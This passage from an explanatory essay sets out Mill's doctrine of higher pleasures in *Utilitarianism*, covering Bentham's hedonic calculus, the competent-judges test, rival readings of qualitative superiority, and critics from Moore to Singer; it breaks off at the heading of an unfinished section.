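# Mill's higher pleasures: the competent judges, Socrates dissatisfied and the satisfied pig

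## What charge was Mill answering, and what did he reply?

The doctrine of higher pleasures is the view that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, so a better pleasure can be worth more than a larger amount of a worse one. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) set it out in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, published as magazine essays in 1861 and as a book in 1863. The same chapter contains his often-quoted remark about Socrates dissatisfied and the fool satisfied.

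Mill was defending two theories. Utilitarianism, a theory of right action, holds that actions are right in proportion as they tend to promote happiness, and that everyone's happiness counts. Hedonism, a theory of what is good in a life, holds that only pleasure and the absence of pain are good in themselves. Mill defined happiness as "pleasure, and the absence of pain", so his utilitarianism depended on his hedonism, and readers who found the hedonism degrading had a reason to reject both. He answered them with his account of higher pleasures.

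### Bentham's measure of pleasure

Mill took his hedonism from Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the leading utilitarian of the previous generation and a close associate of Mill's father. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Bentham (1789) argued that legislators deal in pleasures and pains and so must know the value of each. For one person, the value of a pleasure taken by itself depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and "propinquity", or nearness in time. Fecundity (the chance that more pleasures will follow) and purity (the chance that no pains will) are strictly properties of the act that produces the pleasure. Extent is the number of people the act affects. To assess an act, one adds up the pleasures and pains for each person and takes the balance. Bentham thought people should keep this procedure in view and follow it as closely as they could, though he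 did not expect them to carry it out before every decision.

Certainty and nearness matter to somebody who is still choosing. They add nothing to a pleasure once it has arrived, which leaves intensity and duration, and the obvious way to combine those is to multiply them:

value of a pleasure = intensity × duration

Roger Crisp (1997), in the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*, works through an example on this pattern, though Bentham's chapter contains no such formula. In the example, a minute of drinking an ordinary blended whisky is worth one unit of pleasure, and the pleasure of a good single malt is twice as intense. Three minutes of the malt are therefore worth six units, and three minutes of the blend are worth three. But if taking the malt looks greedy and causes the drinker four minutes of embarrassment, at minus one unit a minute, the malt nets only two units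 and the blend is the better choice.

The source of a pleasure has no place in this calculation. Prejudice apart, Bentham wrote in a later book, the children's game of push-pin is worth just as much as "the arts and sciences of music and poetry", a line that Johan Brännmark (2007) quotes in *Pleasure, Preference, and Happiness*. (The snappier version, "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry", is a misquotation, which Crisp traces to Mill's own essay on Bentham.)

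### A doctrine for swine

Mill says that many people find it "utterly mean and grovelling" to suppose that life has no higher end than pleasure, and consider hedonism a doctrine worthy only of swine. He doesn't name anyone who made this charge. Ancient critics had made it against the followers of Epicurus, the Greek philosopher who taught that pleasure is the goal of life, and Mill adds that German, French and English writers had revived it against modern hedonists.

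Crisp thinks Mill almost certainly had Thomas Carlyle in mind. Carlyle was a Scottish essayist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* names him among the friends who helped Mill recover from the breakdown he had in his early twenties. In the pamphlet *Jesuitism* (1850), Carlyle imagined educated pigs writing down their view of the world under the heading "Pig Philosophy". The pigs describe the universe as an immeasurable swine's trough. Moral good is the attainability of pig's-wash, moral evil is its unattainability, and the whole duty of pigs is to increase the first and diminish the second. The passage directly mocks a public whose real religion lies in the stomach and the purse, and it mentions neither Bentham nor utilitarianism. But the pigs' duty has exactly the same form as the utilitarian's, with wash in place of pleasure. Mill names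 Carlyle later in the chapter, but in connection with a different complaint, that human beings have no right to be happy.

The charge is unfair as a description of Bentham. He never told anyone to live on pig's-wash, and a follower of his can say that poetry nearly always yields more pleasure than push-pin in the long run. But Crisp uses a thought experiment to raise a serious worry that survives this reply. An angel offers a soul waiting in heaven a choice between two lives on Earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, with wonderful music, success, cheerfulness, popularity, field sports and death at seventy-seven. The other is the life of an oyster, which has only a mild sensual pleasure, rather like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When the soul asks for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes.

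Crisp gives no figures for the two lives, but suppose Haydn enjoys 1,000 units of pleasure a year and the oyster one. Over his 77 years, Haydn enjoys 77,000 units. The oyster matches that after 77,000 years, and from then on its life is the better one on Bentham's view. If Haydn instead enjoys a million units a year, the oyster needs 77 million years to catch up, and it eventually overtakes him however high his finite rate is. Bentham's defender cannot reply that the oyster would get bored, since Crisp stipulates that it enjoys its ten-millionth bask as much as its first.

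Crisp says many people will refuse to believe that any length of basking could make the oyster's life the better one to have. Their refusal is an intuition about a very strange case, and a stubborn Benthamite could reply that nobody has much intuitive grasp of 77,000 years of anything. Crisp also points out that the problem is not specific to pleasure, since many non-hedonist theories face it if they place all goods on one additive scale. The case does show the respectable thought behind the insult about pigs, which is that certain things in a human life cannot be counted as units of what the pig or the oyster also has.

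### Mill's reply, step by step

Mill opens with the answer he says the Epicureans always gave, that their accusers are the ones who degrade human nature, because they assume people are capable of no pleasures except a pig's. If that were true, the comparison would be no insult, since a rule of life good enough for pigs would be good enough for people. The comparison is insulting because a beast's pleasures do not satisfy a human being's idea of happiness. People have faculties "more elevated than the animal appetites", and once aware of them, they do not regard anything as happiness unless it satisfies those faculties too. Mill adds that every known Epicurean theory values the pleasures of the intellect, of feeling and imagination, and of the moral sentiments much more highly than those of mere sensation. He thinks the Epicureans made mistakes in working out their system, and wants Stoic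 and Christian elements added to it.

Humans can enjoy pleasures that pigs cannot, but that alone does not show that these pleasures are better. Earlier utilitarians had argued that mental pleasures are superior chiefly because of their "greater permanency, safety, uncostliness". A love of reading, for example, lasts into old age, causes no hangovers and costs little. Mill calls these circumstantial advantages. Some of them fit under Bentham's headings of fecundity and purity, and Mill agrees that utilitarians have "fully proved their case" on all of them.

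The example of the oyster shows why Mill might want more than this reply. The oyster's pleasure can last as long as the soul likes, and it is perfectly safe and free. A defence of Haydn that relies on circumstantial advantages therefore fails when the circumstances change.

Mill therefore moves to what he calls "higher ground". He claims that some kinds of pleasure are more desirable and more valuable than others because of what they are, and that a utilitarian can say so "with entire consistency". His one-sentence argument is that people consider quality as well as quantity when estimating everything else, so it would be absurd to estimate pleasure by quantity alone.

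Mill then has to explain what quality is, and he offers a test. If all or almost all of the people who have experienced two pleasures decidedly prefer one, "irrespective of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it", that one is the more desirable. The clause on obligation excludes preferences based on duty. A woman who would rather sit with a sick friend than go to the theatre may be choosing out of duty, and then her choice is not evidence about which evening she would enjoy more.

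Mill draws a stronger conclusion when the preference is stronger. Suppose competent judges place one pleasure so far above another that they prefer it even knowing that it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other "which their nature is capable of". Then we may credit it with a superiority in quality that makes quantity, by comparison, "of small account". The condition about discontent rules out judges who like poetry only while it is comfortable. The words "any quantity" bear on the oyster, because a judge who refuses every quantity will not be won over by a longer oyster life. But Mill limits the quantity to what the judge's own nature can take in, which is less than the angel was offering, and his readers still dispute how large a superiority he meant.

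Mill then moves from comparing single pleasures to comparing whole ways of living, or "modes of existence". He calls it "an unquestionable fact" that the judges, who are equally acquainted with both kinds and equally capable of enjoying both, markedly prefer the life that employs their higher faculties. Few people, he says, would agree to become one of the lower animals in return for the fullest allowance of a beast's pleasures. No intelligent person would consent to be a fool, no instructed person to be an ignoramus, and no person of feeling and conscience to be selfish and base, even if convinced that the fool, the dunce or the rascal is more contented. Mill allows one exception, which is that a person in extreme unhappiness might exchange his lot for almost any other.

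Mill calls it an "unquestionable fact" that people who know and can enjoy both kinds of pleasure prefer a way of life that uses their higher faculties. His only evidence is his confidence that readers will recognise this. Brännmark remarks that the fact "might quite possibly be questioned" and calls it Mill's conjecture. Without it, the test is only a procedure for ranking pleasures, and the judges might rank poetry below the lower ones.

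Mill also asks why people refuse such exchanges, given that a being with higher faculties needs more to make him happy and can probably suffer more acutely. He says we may attribute the refusal to pride, to the love of liberty and personal independence, to which the Stoics appealed, or to the love of power or excitement, but he thinks the best name for it is "a sense of dignity". He holds that all human beings have this sense in some form, roughly in proportion to their higher faculties. Where it is strong, it is so essential a part of a person's happiness that he could not want anything that conflicts with it for more than a moment. Mill thus makes dignity part of happiness, and critics have asked whether a hedonist may do that.

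### Happiness, content and the famous sentence

An opponent might grant all this and conclude that the higher life nobly sacrifices happiness for dignity. Mill answers that this confuses happiness with content. To be content is to have one's desires satisfied, and a being with a low capacity for enjoyment has the best chance of that because it wants so little. A highly endowed being will always feel that any happiness open to it is imperfect, but it can learn to bear the imperfections. It will not envy a creature that fails to notice them only because it cannot feel the good they spoil. For example, a listener who winces at a wrong note in a quartet would not envy a man who has no complaints because he hears only noise. Mill claims that the superior being is happier only "in anything like equal circumstances", so he is not saying that a philosopher under torture is happier than a fool in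 an armchair.

Mill then writes, "It is better to be a human being dissatisfied than a pig satisfied ..." He adds that if the pig or the fool disagrees, it is because each knows only its own side of the question, while the human being and Socrates know both.

People often merge Mill's two comparisons into one. Geoffrey Klempner (2012), in *Why dissatisfied Socrates is better than a satisfied pig*, has Mill asserting that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied. This is much easier to accept than the original, because it compares the most admired of philosophers with a farm animal. Mill's first comparison is between a pig and any human being, however ordinary. His second is between Socrates and a fool. Readers who accept the first may well reject the second, because it commits Mill to saying that a person with a cultivated mind is better off than one who lacks it and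 does not miss it.

Mill also does not say that dissatisfaction is good. A satisfied Socrates would be better off still. On the wording, Brännmark adds that Mill does not prefer an unhappy Socrates to a happy fool. Mill's Socrates lacks some of what he wanted but is still the happier of the two. Later in the chapter, Mill describes a happy life as one with few and passing pains, many and various pleasures, more activity than passivity, and no expectation of more from life than it can give. He thought almost everyone could have such a life if not for bad education and bad social arrangements.

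Mill attributes the choice of lower pleasures by people capable of higher ones to weakness of character and the decay of unused capacities. He then declares the competent judges' verdict final, with the majority deciding where they differ. He argues that quantity must be judged the same way, since only people who have felt two pains can say which is sharper.

After several pages on the doctrine of higher pleasures, Mill remarks that utilitarianism could do without it. The utilitarian standard is the greatest amount of happiness altogether, and Mill argues that even if a noble character is not always happier for its nobleness, it undoubtedly makes other people happier. Utilitarians would therefore have to cultivate nobleness even if each person's own were "a sheer deduction" from his happiness, a supposition Mill thinks absurd. This argument protects the utilitarian theory of right action,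 but it would not have satisfied Carlyle. It makes nobleness valuable for its effects on other people, and it leaves open whether those effects are just more of the pleasures a pig could enjoy.

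## What is a higher-quality pleasure, and can a hedonist believe in one?

Mill says there is "but one possible answer" to the question of what a difference in quality means, but he seems to give two. The first is that the judges decidedly prefer one pleasure to the other. The second, stricter test is that they would not give it up for any quantity of the other that they could enjoy. Readers disagree about whether a pleasure has to pass the second test to count as higher in quality, and so about how much better Mill thought a higher pleasure is.

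"Higher" is a comparative word. Crisp prefers the taste of a certain café's cappuccino to any amount of scratching an itch, but would not give up reading philosophy for any amount of the cappuccino. So the coffee is a higher pleasure in one comparison and a lower one in the other. Saunders (2010), in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, likens the word to "taller", and ranks chess above draughts and draughts above push-pin. On both accounts, pleasures do not divide into two fixed classes.

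### How much better is a higher pleasure?

On the most modest reading, quality is an extra weight. Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, attributes this reading to Christoph Schmidt-Petri and Dale Miller. They think that the first test is enough, so a pleasure has higher quality if the judges prefer it to an equal amount of another, and that the stricter test picks out cases where its quality is very much higher. Saunders agrees, pointing out that in the stricter sentence Mill says only what follows *if* judges refuse every quantity of the other pleasure, and never that they always do. Similarly, a drinker may prefer a glass of superior wine to a bottle of poor wine, and still take the whole bottle over a thimbleful of wine that is only slightly better.

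Beaumont thinks a higher pleasure must pass both tests, since Mill promised a single answer. He also cites Mill's complaint that Bentham sacrificed clarity by never letting one sentence overstate the truth and the next correct it, which suggests that Mill saw nothing wrong with writing that way himself. A higher pleasure must then outweigh all the lower pleasure one person could experience, which Beaumont calls the lifetime reading.

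The lexical reading removes that limit. One pleasure is lexically superior to another if the smallest amount of it outweighs any finite amount of the other. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters tie. Beaumont names Jonathan Riley among the reading's defenders, and Crisp also attributes a lexical view to Mill, though he thinks Mill was wrong to hold it. The best evidence is a diary entry of 1854, in which Mill wrote that "less of a higher kind is preferable to more of a lower" and set no limit on how much more. But a single line in a diary is weak evidence, and Mill included the limit in the published work.

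An example that Beaumont adapts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson shows the difference. It compares a life with plenty of pleasure from books and none from dessert, one with the reverse, and one with slightly less reading than the first and plenty of dessert. Beaumont gives no numbers, but suppose the lives contain the following units of pleasure, where a unit of either kind has the same intensity and duration.

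| Reading | Life 1: 100 books, 0 dessert | Life 2: 0 books, 100 dessert | Life 3: 99 books, 100 dessert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight: a book unit is worth 10 | 1,000 | 100 | **1,090** |
| Lifetime: a book unit is worth 1,000, and a life holds at most 500 dessert units | **100,000** | 100 | 99,100 |
| Lexical: books first, dessert only to break ties | **first** | third | second |

Most people would choose Life 3, and find it absurd to give up every dessert they will ever eat for one per cent more reading. Crisp similarly says it seems quite rational to skip Jane Austen's *Northanger Abbey* in return for a huge and varied amount of lower pleasure. The extra-weight reading also ranks Life 3 first, while the lifetime and lexical readings rank Life 1 first. Those two give different rankings only when the dessert is spread over several people. Three lives filled with dessert contain 1,500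 units, which outweigh one book unit on the lifetime reading, but no number of such lives would outweigh it on the lexical reading.

The extra-weight reading has trouble with the oyster, however. If Haydn's 77,000 units count ten times over, the oyster still overtakes him, but after 770,000 years instead of 77,000. Saunders can reply that Mill was talking about quantities that human nature could take in, and that no human being lives for 770,000 years. He can also say that Haydn's pleasures are among the few whose superiority makes quantity irrelevant. But he would then be relying on the stricter test in the case that troubled people most.

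A weaker kind of superiority preserves both intuitions. When Crisp first states Mill's view, he says that no amount of certain lower pleasures can be worth more than *some finite amount* of certain higher ones. *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) calls this weak superiority, and reserves "strong superiority" for the case where *any* amount of the better good is enough. Suppose a book unit is worth 10, and dessert adds less and less to a life, so that 100 units of it are worth 100 in all and no quantity is worth 200. Life 3 still beats Life 1 by 1,090 to 1,000, yet no quantity of dessert on its own approaches the value of Life 1. Mill's wording allows this, since judges who would never "resign" reading altogether might still trade one novel for a lifetime of puddings. This is probably the most believable version of the doctrine. The drawback is that the oyster's ten-millionth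 bask must add less to its life than the first did, although the oyster enjoys it just as much.

### Ranking whole ways of living

Beaumont has a different answer to the dessert problem. Mill's main examples of a difference in quality compare ways of living, the human being's with the pig's and the intelligent person's with the fool's. Beaumont suggests that Mill is ranking the enjoyment a person takes in a whole way of living. This enjoyment grows out of many smaller pleasures over time and need not equal their sum. Reading and eating dessert both belong to a human way of living, and Socrates does not eat dessert in a pig's frame of mind. Somebody who prefers Life 3 to Life 1 is therefore choosing more variety within one way of living, and has not ranked a lower pleasure above a higher one.

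The reply also answers an easy counterexample that compares a lifetime of piggish pleasure with one second of human thought, since one second is too short to be a sample of a human way of living. Beaumont leaves open whether the smallest sample would be a day, a week or longer.

Beaumont's reading fits some of Mill's text better than the rest. Mill also discusses people who choose sensual indulgences over higher pleasures from day to day, and he treats that as a mistake within a human life. Beaumont explains that these choices show which mode a person occupies, or lead to a fall into a lower one because neglected capacities decay. That is possible, but Beaumont also allows that, for one person, reading and dessert may differ only in quantity. The same would then be true of poetry and push-pin, and Bentham would have been right about his notorious comparison.

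The appeal to modes of existence makes a very large gap in value plausible when two ways of living are far apart, but does little to make it plausible when they are close. It is easy to believe that a week as a human being is worth more than a pig's whole life. Mill's comparison of the instructed person with the ignoramus is a harder case. If a month is the smallest sample of the instructed life, then on the lifetime reading that month is worth more than seventy contented years as an ignoramus. Few educated people would give up the seventy years for the month if they had to die at the end of it.

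### Many lives and gradual steps

The size of the gap also matters when one compares populations. The British philosopher Derek Parfit described what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better, sufficiently large population in which everybody's life is barely worth living. If 1,000 people enjoy 100 units each, 100,001 people with one unit each have the larger total. Parfit also described a version within a single life, quoted by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, which compares a "Century of Ecstasy" with an endless "Drab Eternity" of muzak and potatoes. He thought no amount of the second could be as good for him as the first.

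Lexical superiority blocks the conclusion if the drab lives contain only lower pleasures. But if each drab life includes a minute of poetry, those minutes add up too, so the block is less secure than it seems. Lexical superiority also risks the opposite problem, which Beaumont calls the Extreme Conclusion, where one person whose life is of slightly higher quality would outweigh any number of people with good lives. Applied to Mill's own list, this would mean that a single instructed person counts for more than any number of happy ignoramuses.

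The lifetime reading does not commit Mill to that result. On the numbers used above, with a pig's life holding 500 units, three pig lives outweigh the smallest sample of human life, and 201 outweigh a human life of 100 such samples. Someone who finds this repugnant can add, as Beaumont suggests, that only a few gaps, perhaps including the one between human and pig, cannot be bridged by any number of lives. This is an attractive middle position, though Mill never says which gaps these are.

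Crisp, who accepts that there are such gaps, raises a puzzle about them in a footnote. If we arrange pleasures in a series from the lowest bodily ones to the highest intellectual ones, so that neighbours barely differ, the unbridgeable gap has to appear somewhere along it. It is hard to see why a tiny change in a pleasure should make an infinite difference to its value.

In *Millian Superiorities* (2005), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that the first good in a series can be strongly superior to the last, meaning that one item of it is worth more than any number of the last, even if no good in the series is strongly superior to the next. For example, suppose the first items of three goods are worth 5, 3 and 2, and each further item of the same kind adds half as much as the one before. Any number of the third good is then worth less than 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, so a single item of the first, at 5,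 is worth more. But three items of the second good are worth 5.25, more than one of the first, and three of the third are worth 3.5, more than one of the second.

They also prove that weak superiority cannot be spread out like this, because if the first item in a series is weakly superior to the last, some item must be weakly superior to its immediate neighbour. In the example, two items of the first good are worth 7.5, while any number of the second is worth less than 6. The puzzle is therefore smaller, but it remains for the version of Mill's view that handled the desserts best. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note in the later paper that one can take the result as an argument against value superiority, or as a sign that superiority is a less radical difference than it sounds.

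All of this depends on letting extra items add less and less value. Riley (2008), in *Millian Qualitative Superiorities and Utilitarianism, Part I*, objects that a hedonist cannot do that. He thinks each unit of pleasure must contribute as much value as every other, so one pleasure can be superior in Mill's sense only by being infinitely superior. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that the premise is ambiguous. Each unit contributes as much as any other within a given whole, but it does not follow that a unit contributes as much to a large whole as to a small one.

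### The charge of inconsistency

Mill's early critics thought hedonism did not permit differences of quality between pleasures. If the better pleasure is better because it is more pleasant, they argued, then the difference in quality is only a difference in quantity, and Mill's view is the same as Bentham's. If it is better for some other reason, then something besides pleasure is good, and Mill is no longer a hedonist.

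Henry Sidgwick, the leading utilitarian of the generation after Mill, was himself a hedonist. Skelton (2019) explains in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development* that Sidgwick held that a pleasure's value depends only on its pleasantness, and that an appeal to quality brings in "a non-hedonic ground of preference". F. H. Bradley, who was not a utilitarian, asked how anyone could weigh a little of a higher pleasure against a lot of a lower one without a common measure. "You must go to quantity or nothing", he wrote (quoted in Saunders).

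The fullest version comes from Sidgwick's former student G. E. Moore (1903), in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*. Mill says elsewhere in *Utilitarianism* that to think an object desirable and to think it pleasant are the same thing. Moore argues that the judges' preference can therefore show only that one pleasure is pleasanter than the other. He holds that "pleasant" must name one quality that all pleasant things share, so a pleasanter thing simply has more of it. By analogy, he says, if colour were the only good, there could be no reason to prefer red to blue unless red were somehow more of a colour. Moore concluded that one must choose between hedonism and differences in quality between pleasures, and he gave up hedonism.

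Crisp replies that this argument begs the question by assuming that only intensity and duration can make an experience more pleasurable, which Mill denies. Mill can say that the kind of pleasure also affects how pleasurable it is. Being intellectual is then not a separate good, just as lasting four minutes is not, because each matters only through its effect on how pleasurable the experience is. If someone asks why the kind of pleasure has this effect, Mill can call it a brute fact, as Bentham has to do for intensity.

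Mill's text partly supports this reply. He asks what makes one pleasure more valuable "merely as a pleasure", and which mode of existence is "most grateful to the feelings". Gibbs (1986) concludes in *Higher and Lower Pleasures* that Mill comes close to calling mental pleasures more pleasant. Gibbs also points to a parallel argument in Plato's *Republic*, where the wise, who alone have tried every kind of pleasure, testify that the life of the mind is the most pleasant. But David Brink observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the judges prefer the higher pleasure even though they know it brings more discontent, which suggests that it may not be more pleasant even for them. Gibbs would answer with Mill's distinction between happiness and content.

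Other defenders argue that Mill could have been consistent even on Moore's terms. Fletcher (2008), in *Mill, Moore, and Intrinsic Value*, says that quality might be part of a pleasure's own nature, so a hedonist could call one kind better without calling it more of a pleasure. He also borrows Moore's idea of an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of its parts. For example, a pleasure worth 5 and the use of a higher faculty, worth nothing by itself, might make a whole worth 10, while the same pleasure with the use of a lower faculty would make a whole worth only 5. Fletcher does not claim that Mill had this in mind, and a critic could fairly ask whether pleasure is still the only good in a theory where the faculty involved can double its value.

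In *Mill, Moore, and the consistency of qualified hedonism* (1997), Fred Feldman traces the problem to the usual wording of hedonism. "Pleasure alone is intrinsically good" suggests that exactly one thing is good, but hedonists believe that many things are, including particular lives and experiences, and that these differ in value. Feldman thinks such formulas are too confused for anyone to test their consistency. Fletcher draws on Feldman for a further defence, which assigns value to states of affairs, such as somebody enjoying Plato or somebody enjoying a spin on an office chair. The source of the enjoyment is part of each state of affairs, so the two can differ in value even if the feelings are equally strong and last equally long.

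These replies show that the words "pleasure" and "quality" don't produce a plain contradiction, but not that the position is well motivated. Saunders describes a drinker who cares about nothing but wine and cares how good the wine is. He also cites the philosopher E. F. Carritt, who mockingly compared Mill to a man saying, "I care for nothing but money, but it must be honestly come by". The drinker is consistent because a fine flavour makes wine better as wine, whereas Carritt's man is inconsistent because honesty doesn't make money better as money. Mill needs the involvement of intellect to improve a pleasure as a pleasure, as flavour improves wine. Crisp asserts as a brute fact that it does, but someone who doesn't already think so has been given little reason to agree. Crisp himself recognises the difficulty and asks why, if nobility can make an experience more enjoyable and thereby better,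 it can't add something to a life on its own.

### Dignity and the perfectionist reading

T. H. Green, another Victorian critic, based his objection on Mill's remark that a sense of dignity best explains why people refuse to sink to a lower existence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument, judges with a sense of dignity prefer a life of thought and feeling because they see that it is worth more, so the pleasure follows from the worth. Brink compares this to Socrates' question to Euthyphro, whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious. If they have a reason for loving it, their love cannot be what makes it pious.

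A hedonist can read the passage differently. The other motives Mill mentions, such as pride, are psychological causes and need not be insights into anything, and the sense of dignity may be another such cause. Perhaps people with a strong sense of dignity would be miserable as fools. This reading protects Mill's hedonism but somewhat weakens his conclusion. If dignity is only a feeling, it explains why Socrates would hate the fool's life, but it gives no reason to think that life is bad for a fool who has never had the feeling.

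More radically, Brink reads Mill as a perfectionist, someone who holds that a good life consists in exercising the capacities central to one's nature. On this reading, a "higher pleasure" is an activity such as writing poetry, not the feeling it produces. People use the word this way when they call surfing one of their pleasures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that Mill counts music, virtue and health among pleasures later in the book. In *On Liberty* (1859) he bases utility on "the permanent interests of man as a progressive being" and puts great weight on people choosing their own plan of life. Brink thinks perfectionism gives the most consistent account of all these remarks, though he grants that Mill's definition of happiness as pleasure is then misleading.

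Saunders also takes pleasures to be activities, but he thinks Mill is still a hedonist. In English, we can say both that punting gives us pleasure and that punting is one of our pleasures, and Saunders sees no reason to reserve the word "hedonism" for theories about feelings. Since Mill never separated the two senses, Saunders is no more confident of his reading than Crisp can be of the opposite one. He also accepts that reading or punting would hardly be a pleasure for someone who did not enjoy it.

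That condition matters because Mill refused to give any value to nobility that nobody enjoys. He would not accept, as a strict perfectionist must, that a person who exercises every higher faculty without joy is living well. He seems to have wanted activity and enjoyment together. This view is coherent and has much to recommend it, but it is hard to reconcile with his opening claim that pleasure and freedom from pain are the only things desirable as ends.

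## Can anyone judge both sides?

Mill relies on competent judges to detect a higher quality of pleasure, whatever that quality turns out to be. The judges in *Utilitarianism* must know both pleasures, be equally able to enjoy them, and consider only how good each is to have, ignoring its consequences and its "moral attributes". Mill thinks the best judges have "habits of self-consciousness and self-observation", presumably because people can enjoy many things without noticing much about them.

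Crisp adds that a judge must enjoy each pleasure properly. Someone who doesn't understand a word of Hegel might enjoy reading him because it brings back memories of a beautiful lecturer, but this reader cannot judge what the pleasure of philosophy is worth. Crisp also excludes a reader who enjoys Hegel only in comparison with doing nothing in a locked room.

The judges compare kinds of pleasure, not particular occasions. They cannot have experienced the gin and tonic that someone might drink this evening, so they can report only what such drinks are generally like. A verdict in favour of philosophy therefore does not settle what a tired person should do this evening. Crisp warns that anyone who applied the verdict to every choice would lead a very austere life, and would drink gin only when they were incapable of philosophy.

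Hauskeller (2011), in *No Philosophy for Swine*, finds it strange that Mill lets a majority decide when the judges disagree. He asks how they can disagree when Mill has already excluded everyone whose judgement is unreliable, and why a majority could not prefer the lower pleasure if a minority can. Crisp answers the first question by saying that competent people still make mistakes, and that a majority is more likely to be right than a minority. For example, if three judges each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, and judge independently, their majority is right about 65 per cent of the time. With 101 such judges, the figure is about 98 per cent. A majority has this advantage only if the judges are right more often than not and do not all make the same mistake. On the second question, nothing prevents a majority from preferring the lower pleasure, and Mill's procedure must allow that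 result if it is a real test.

### Evidence of value or source of value?

Bentham needs judges too, as Mill points out, because pleasures and pains are not all of one kind and no instrument can measure whether a certain pleasure is worth a certain pain. In the whisky example, before Bentham can multiply anything, someone who has drunk both whiskies has to judge that the malt is twice as intense, and someone who has felt the embarrassment has to judge how much of the pleasure it cancels.

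A follower of Bentham could reply that ranking pleasures is harder than reporting a pain. A person only has to feel a toothache to report how much it hurts, but to rank a concert above a hot bath, they also have to decide how much the differences between the two matter. Crisp recognises this and compares Mill's judges to Aristotle's person of practical wisdom, who gives each feature of a situation the weight it deserves.

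Crisp also uses intensity to argue that the judges' preference for poetry is evidence that poetry is the better pleasure but does not make it better. In the same way, judges call one pain more intense than another because it is more intense. Hauskeller compares the judges to a car dealer, whose own choice of car may help a customer find a good one but does not make the car good. Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, agrees, but cites the philosopher Elijah Millgram for the opposite view, that the verdict itself makes one pleasure better than another. Mill's talk of "determining" and deciding fits either reading.

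If the judges' verdict creates the value, the judges cannot be wrong. If the next generation of judges preferred push-pin to poetry, push-pin would become the better pleasure. If the verdict is only evidence of the value, they could be mistaken. The second view is more believable, but it makes Mill's argument depend on how reliable the judges are.

### The pig's side and the fool's side

No human being has lived as a pig, and Crisp concedes that this is a problem when the judges compare whole lives. He replies that human beings do most of what pigs do, including eating, drinking, sleeping, playing and having sex, so they know more about a pig's life than a pig knows about theirs. This does show that human beings are better informed than pigs, but they may still not know enough to judge. A person eating a good dinner is often thinking about tomorrow, and may have little idea what it is like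 to eat with nothing else in mind, as perhaps a pig does.

Similar doubts apply to the fool. Peter Singer, in *Practical Ethics*, asks whether Socrates can really experience "the joys of idle pleasure in simple things", free of any desire to understand and improve the world. Socrates can lie in the sun for an afternoon, but he still has his own mind and interests. Mill could answer that every instructed person was once uninstructed and may remember it. That helps with the ignoramus, but less with someone who was never able to learn. Singer thinks Mill's "fool" probably means a person with an intellectual disability. He warns that it is hard to rank human lives above animal lives in Mill's way without also ranking the lives of intelligent people above those of people with such disabilities. Few judges have lived both with and without such a disability, and Mill dismisses the fool's testimony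 in advance.

Singer tries to imagine a judge who knows both sides. He supposes that he can turn into a horse, with all and only a horse's experiences, and then back into a man. He can also enter a third state in which he remembers exactly what each life was like. In that state, he chooses between another life as a horse and another as a human, each about as good as such lives can reasonably be. By choosing, he would in effect compare the value a horse's life has for the horse with the value a human life has for the human. Singer is fairly confident that some forms of life would look better than others from this third state, and he expects people generally to prefer lives with more self-awareness and a broader range of experience.

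*Matters of Life and Death*, a set of lecture notes from a philosophy course at the University of Maryland, objects that this judge is biased. A being that can recall two lives articulately and reason about them must have a mind much more like a human's than a horse's, so it would naturally find a horse's life uninteresting. Singer accepts that the third state would be more human in some respects, but not all. A stronger mind also doesn't always prefer the life that uses it, since some adults would gladly be six again even though they reason much better than small children. But nobody knows how far the imagined judge would favour minds like its own, so Singer's case is a good argument that the comparison is meaningful but a weak argument that human life would come out better.

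### Sensualists, scholars and social class

Even among human pleasures, the people who know one side best may know the other badly. Crisp quotes Alan Ryan, who wrote that a philosopher who is "a half-hearted sensualist" cannot estimate the attractions of debauchery, any more than a sensualist flicking through Hume can estimate the pleasures of philosophy. Crisp replies that many philosophers he knows frequently show that they appreciate physical pleasures. This suggests that some people can judge both, though his acquaintances are a small sample. Crisp suspects that Mill himself was a half-hearted sensualist because of his upbringing, but Mill is only one judge. Mill's remark that many people "have broken down in an ineffectual attempt to combine both" is more damaging. If the two kinds of pleasure are that hard to combine, few people will be equally good at enjoying both.

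The judges' background may also bias them. Clark (2010), in *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, describes the suspicion that Mill's distinction is Victorian prejudice, and that he preferred Wordsworth to the music hall because of his class and education. Mill's test excludes preferences based on moral duty, but not preferences based on prestige. A boy whose teachers praise him for reading Wordsworth may come to love the praise and the poems together. If all the judges went to similar schools, adding more of them will not correct this bias.

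Crisp answers the charge of elitism by saying that an unpalatable view may still be true. He adds that Mill is not telling people to take up philosophy if they don't enjoy it, since they would gain nothing from it. Both points are right, but neither shows that schooling helped the judges see what poetry is worth rather than just teaching them to admire it.

Millgram, in *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes*, argues that Mill's own principles required him to explain the judges' preference. Mill held that we can't safely extend an observed regularity to new conditions until we have derived it from causal laws. If the only known judges were educated Victorians, their agreement might not outlast Victorian education. Mill took his causal laws of the mind from associationism, a theory on which pleasure spreads from one idea to others that a person connects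 with it. Someone who had a happy childhood, for instance, comes to like the neighbourhood where they spent it. Millgram thinks Mill had this sort of explanation in mind for the higher pleasures. But association would explain a love of poetry that came from school prizes just as well, and the explanation would help Mill only if it traced the preference to the poetry itself.

### Does the preference exist?

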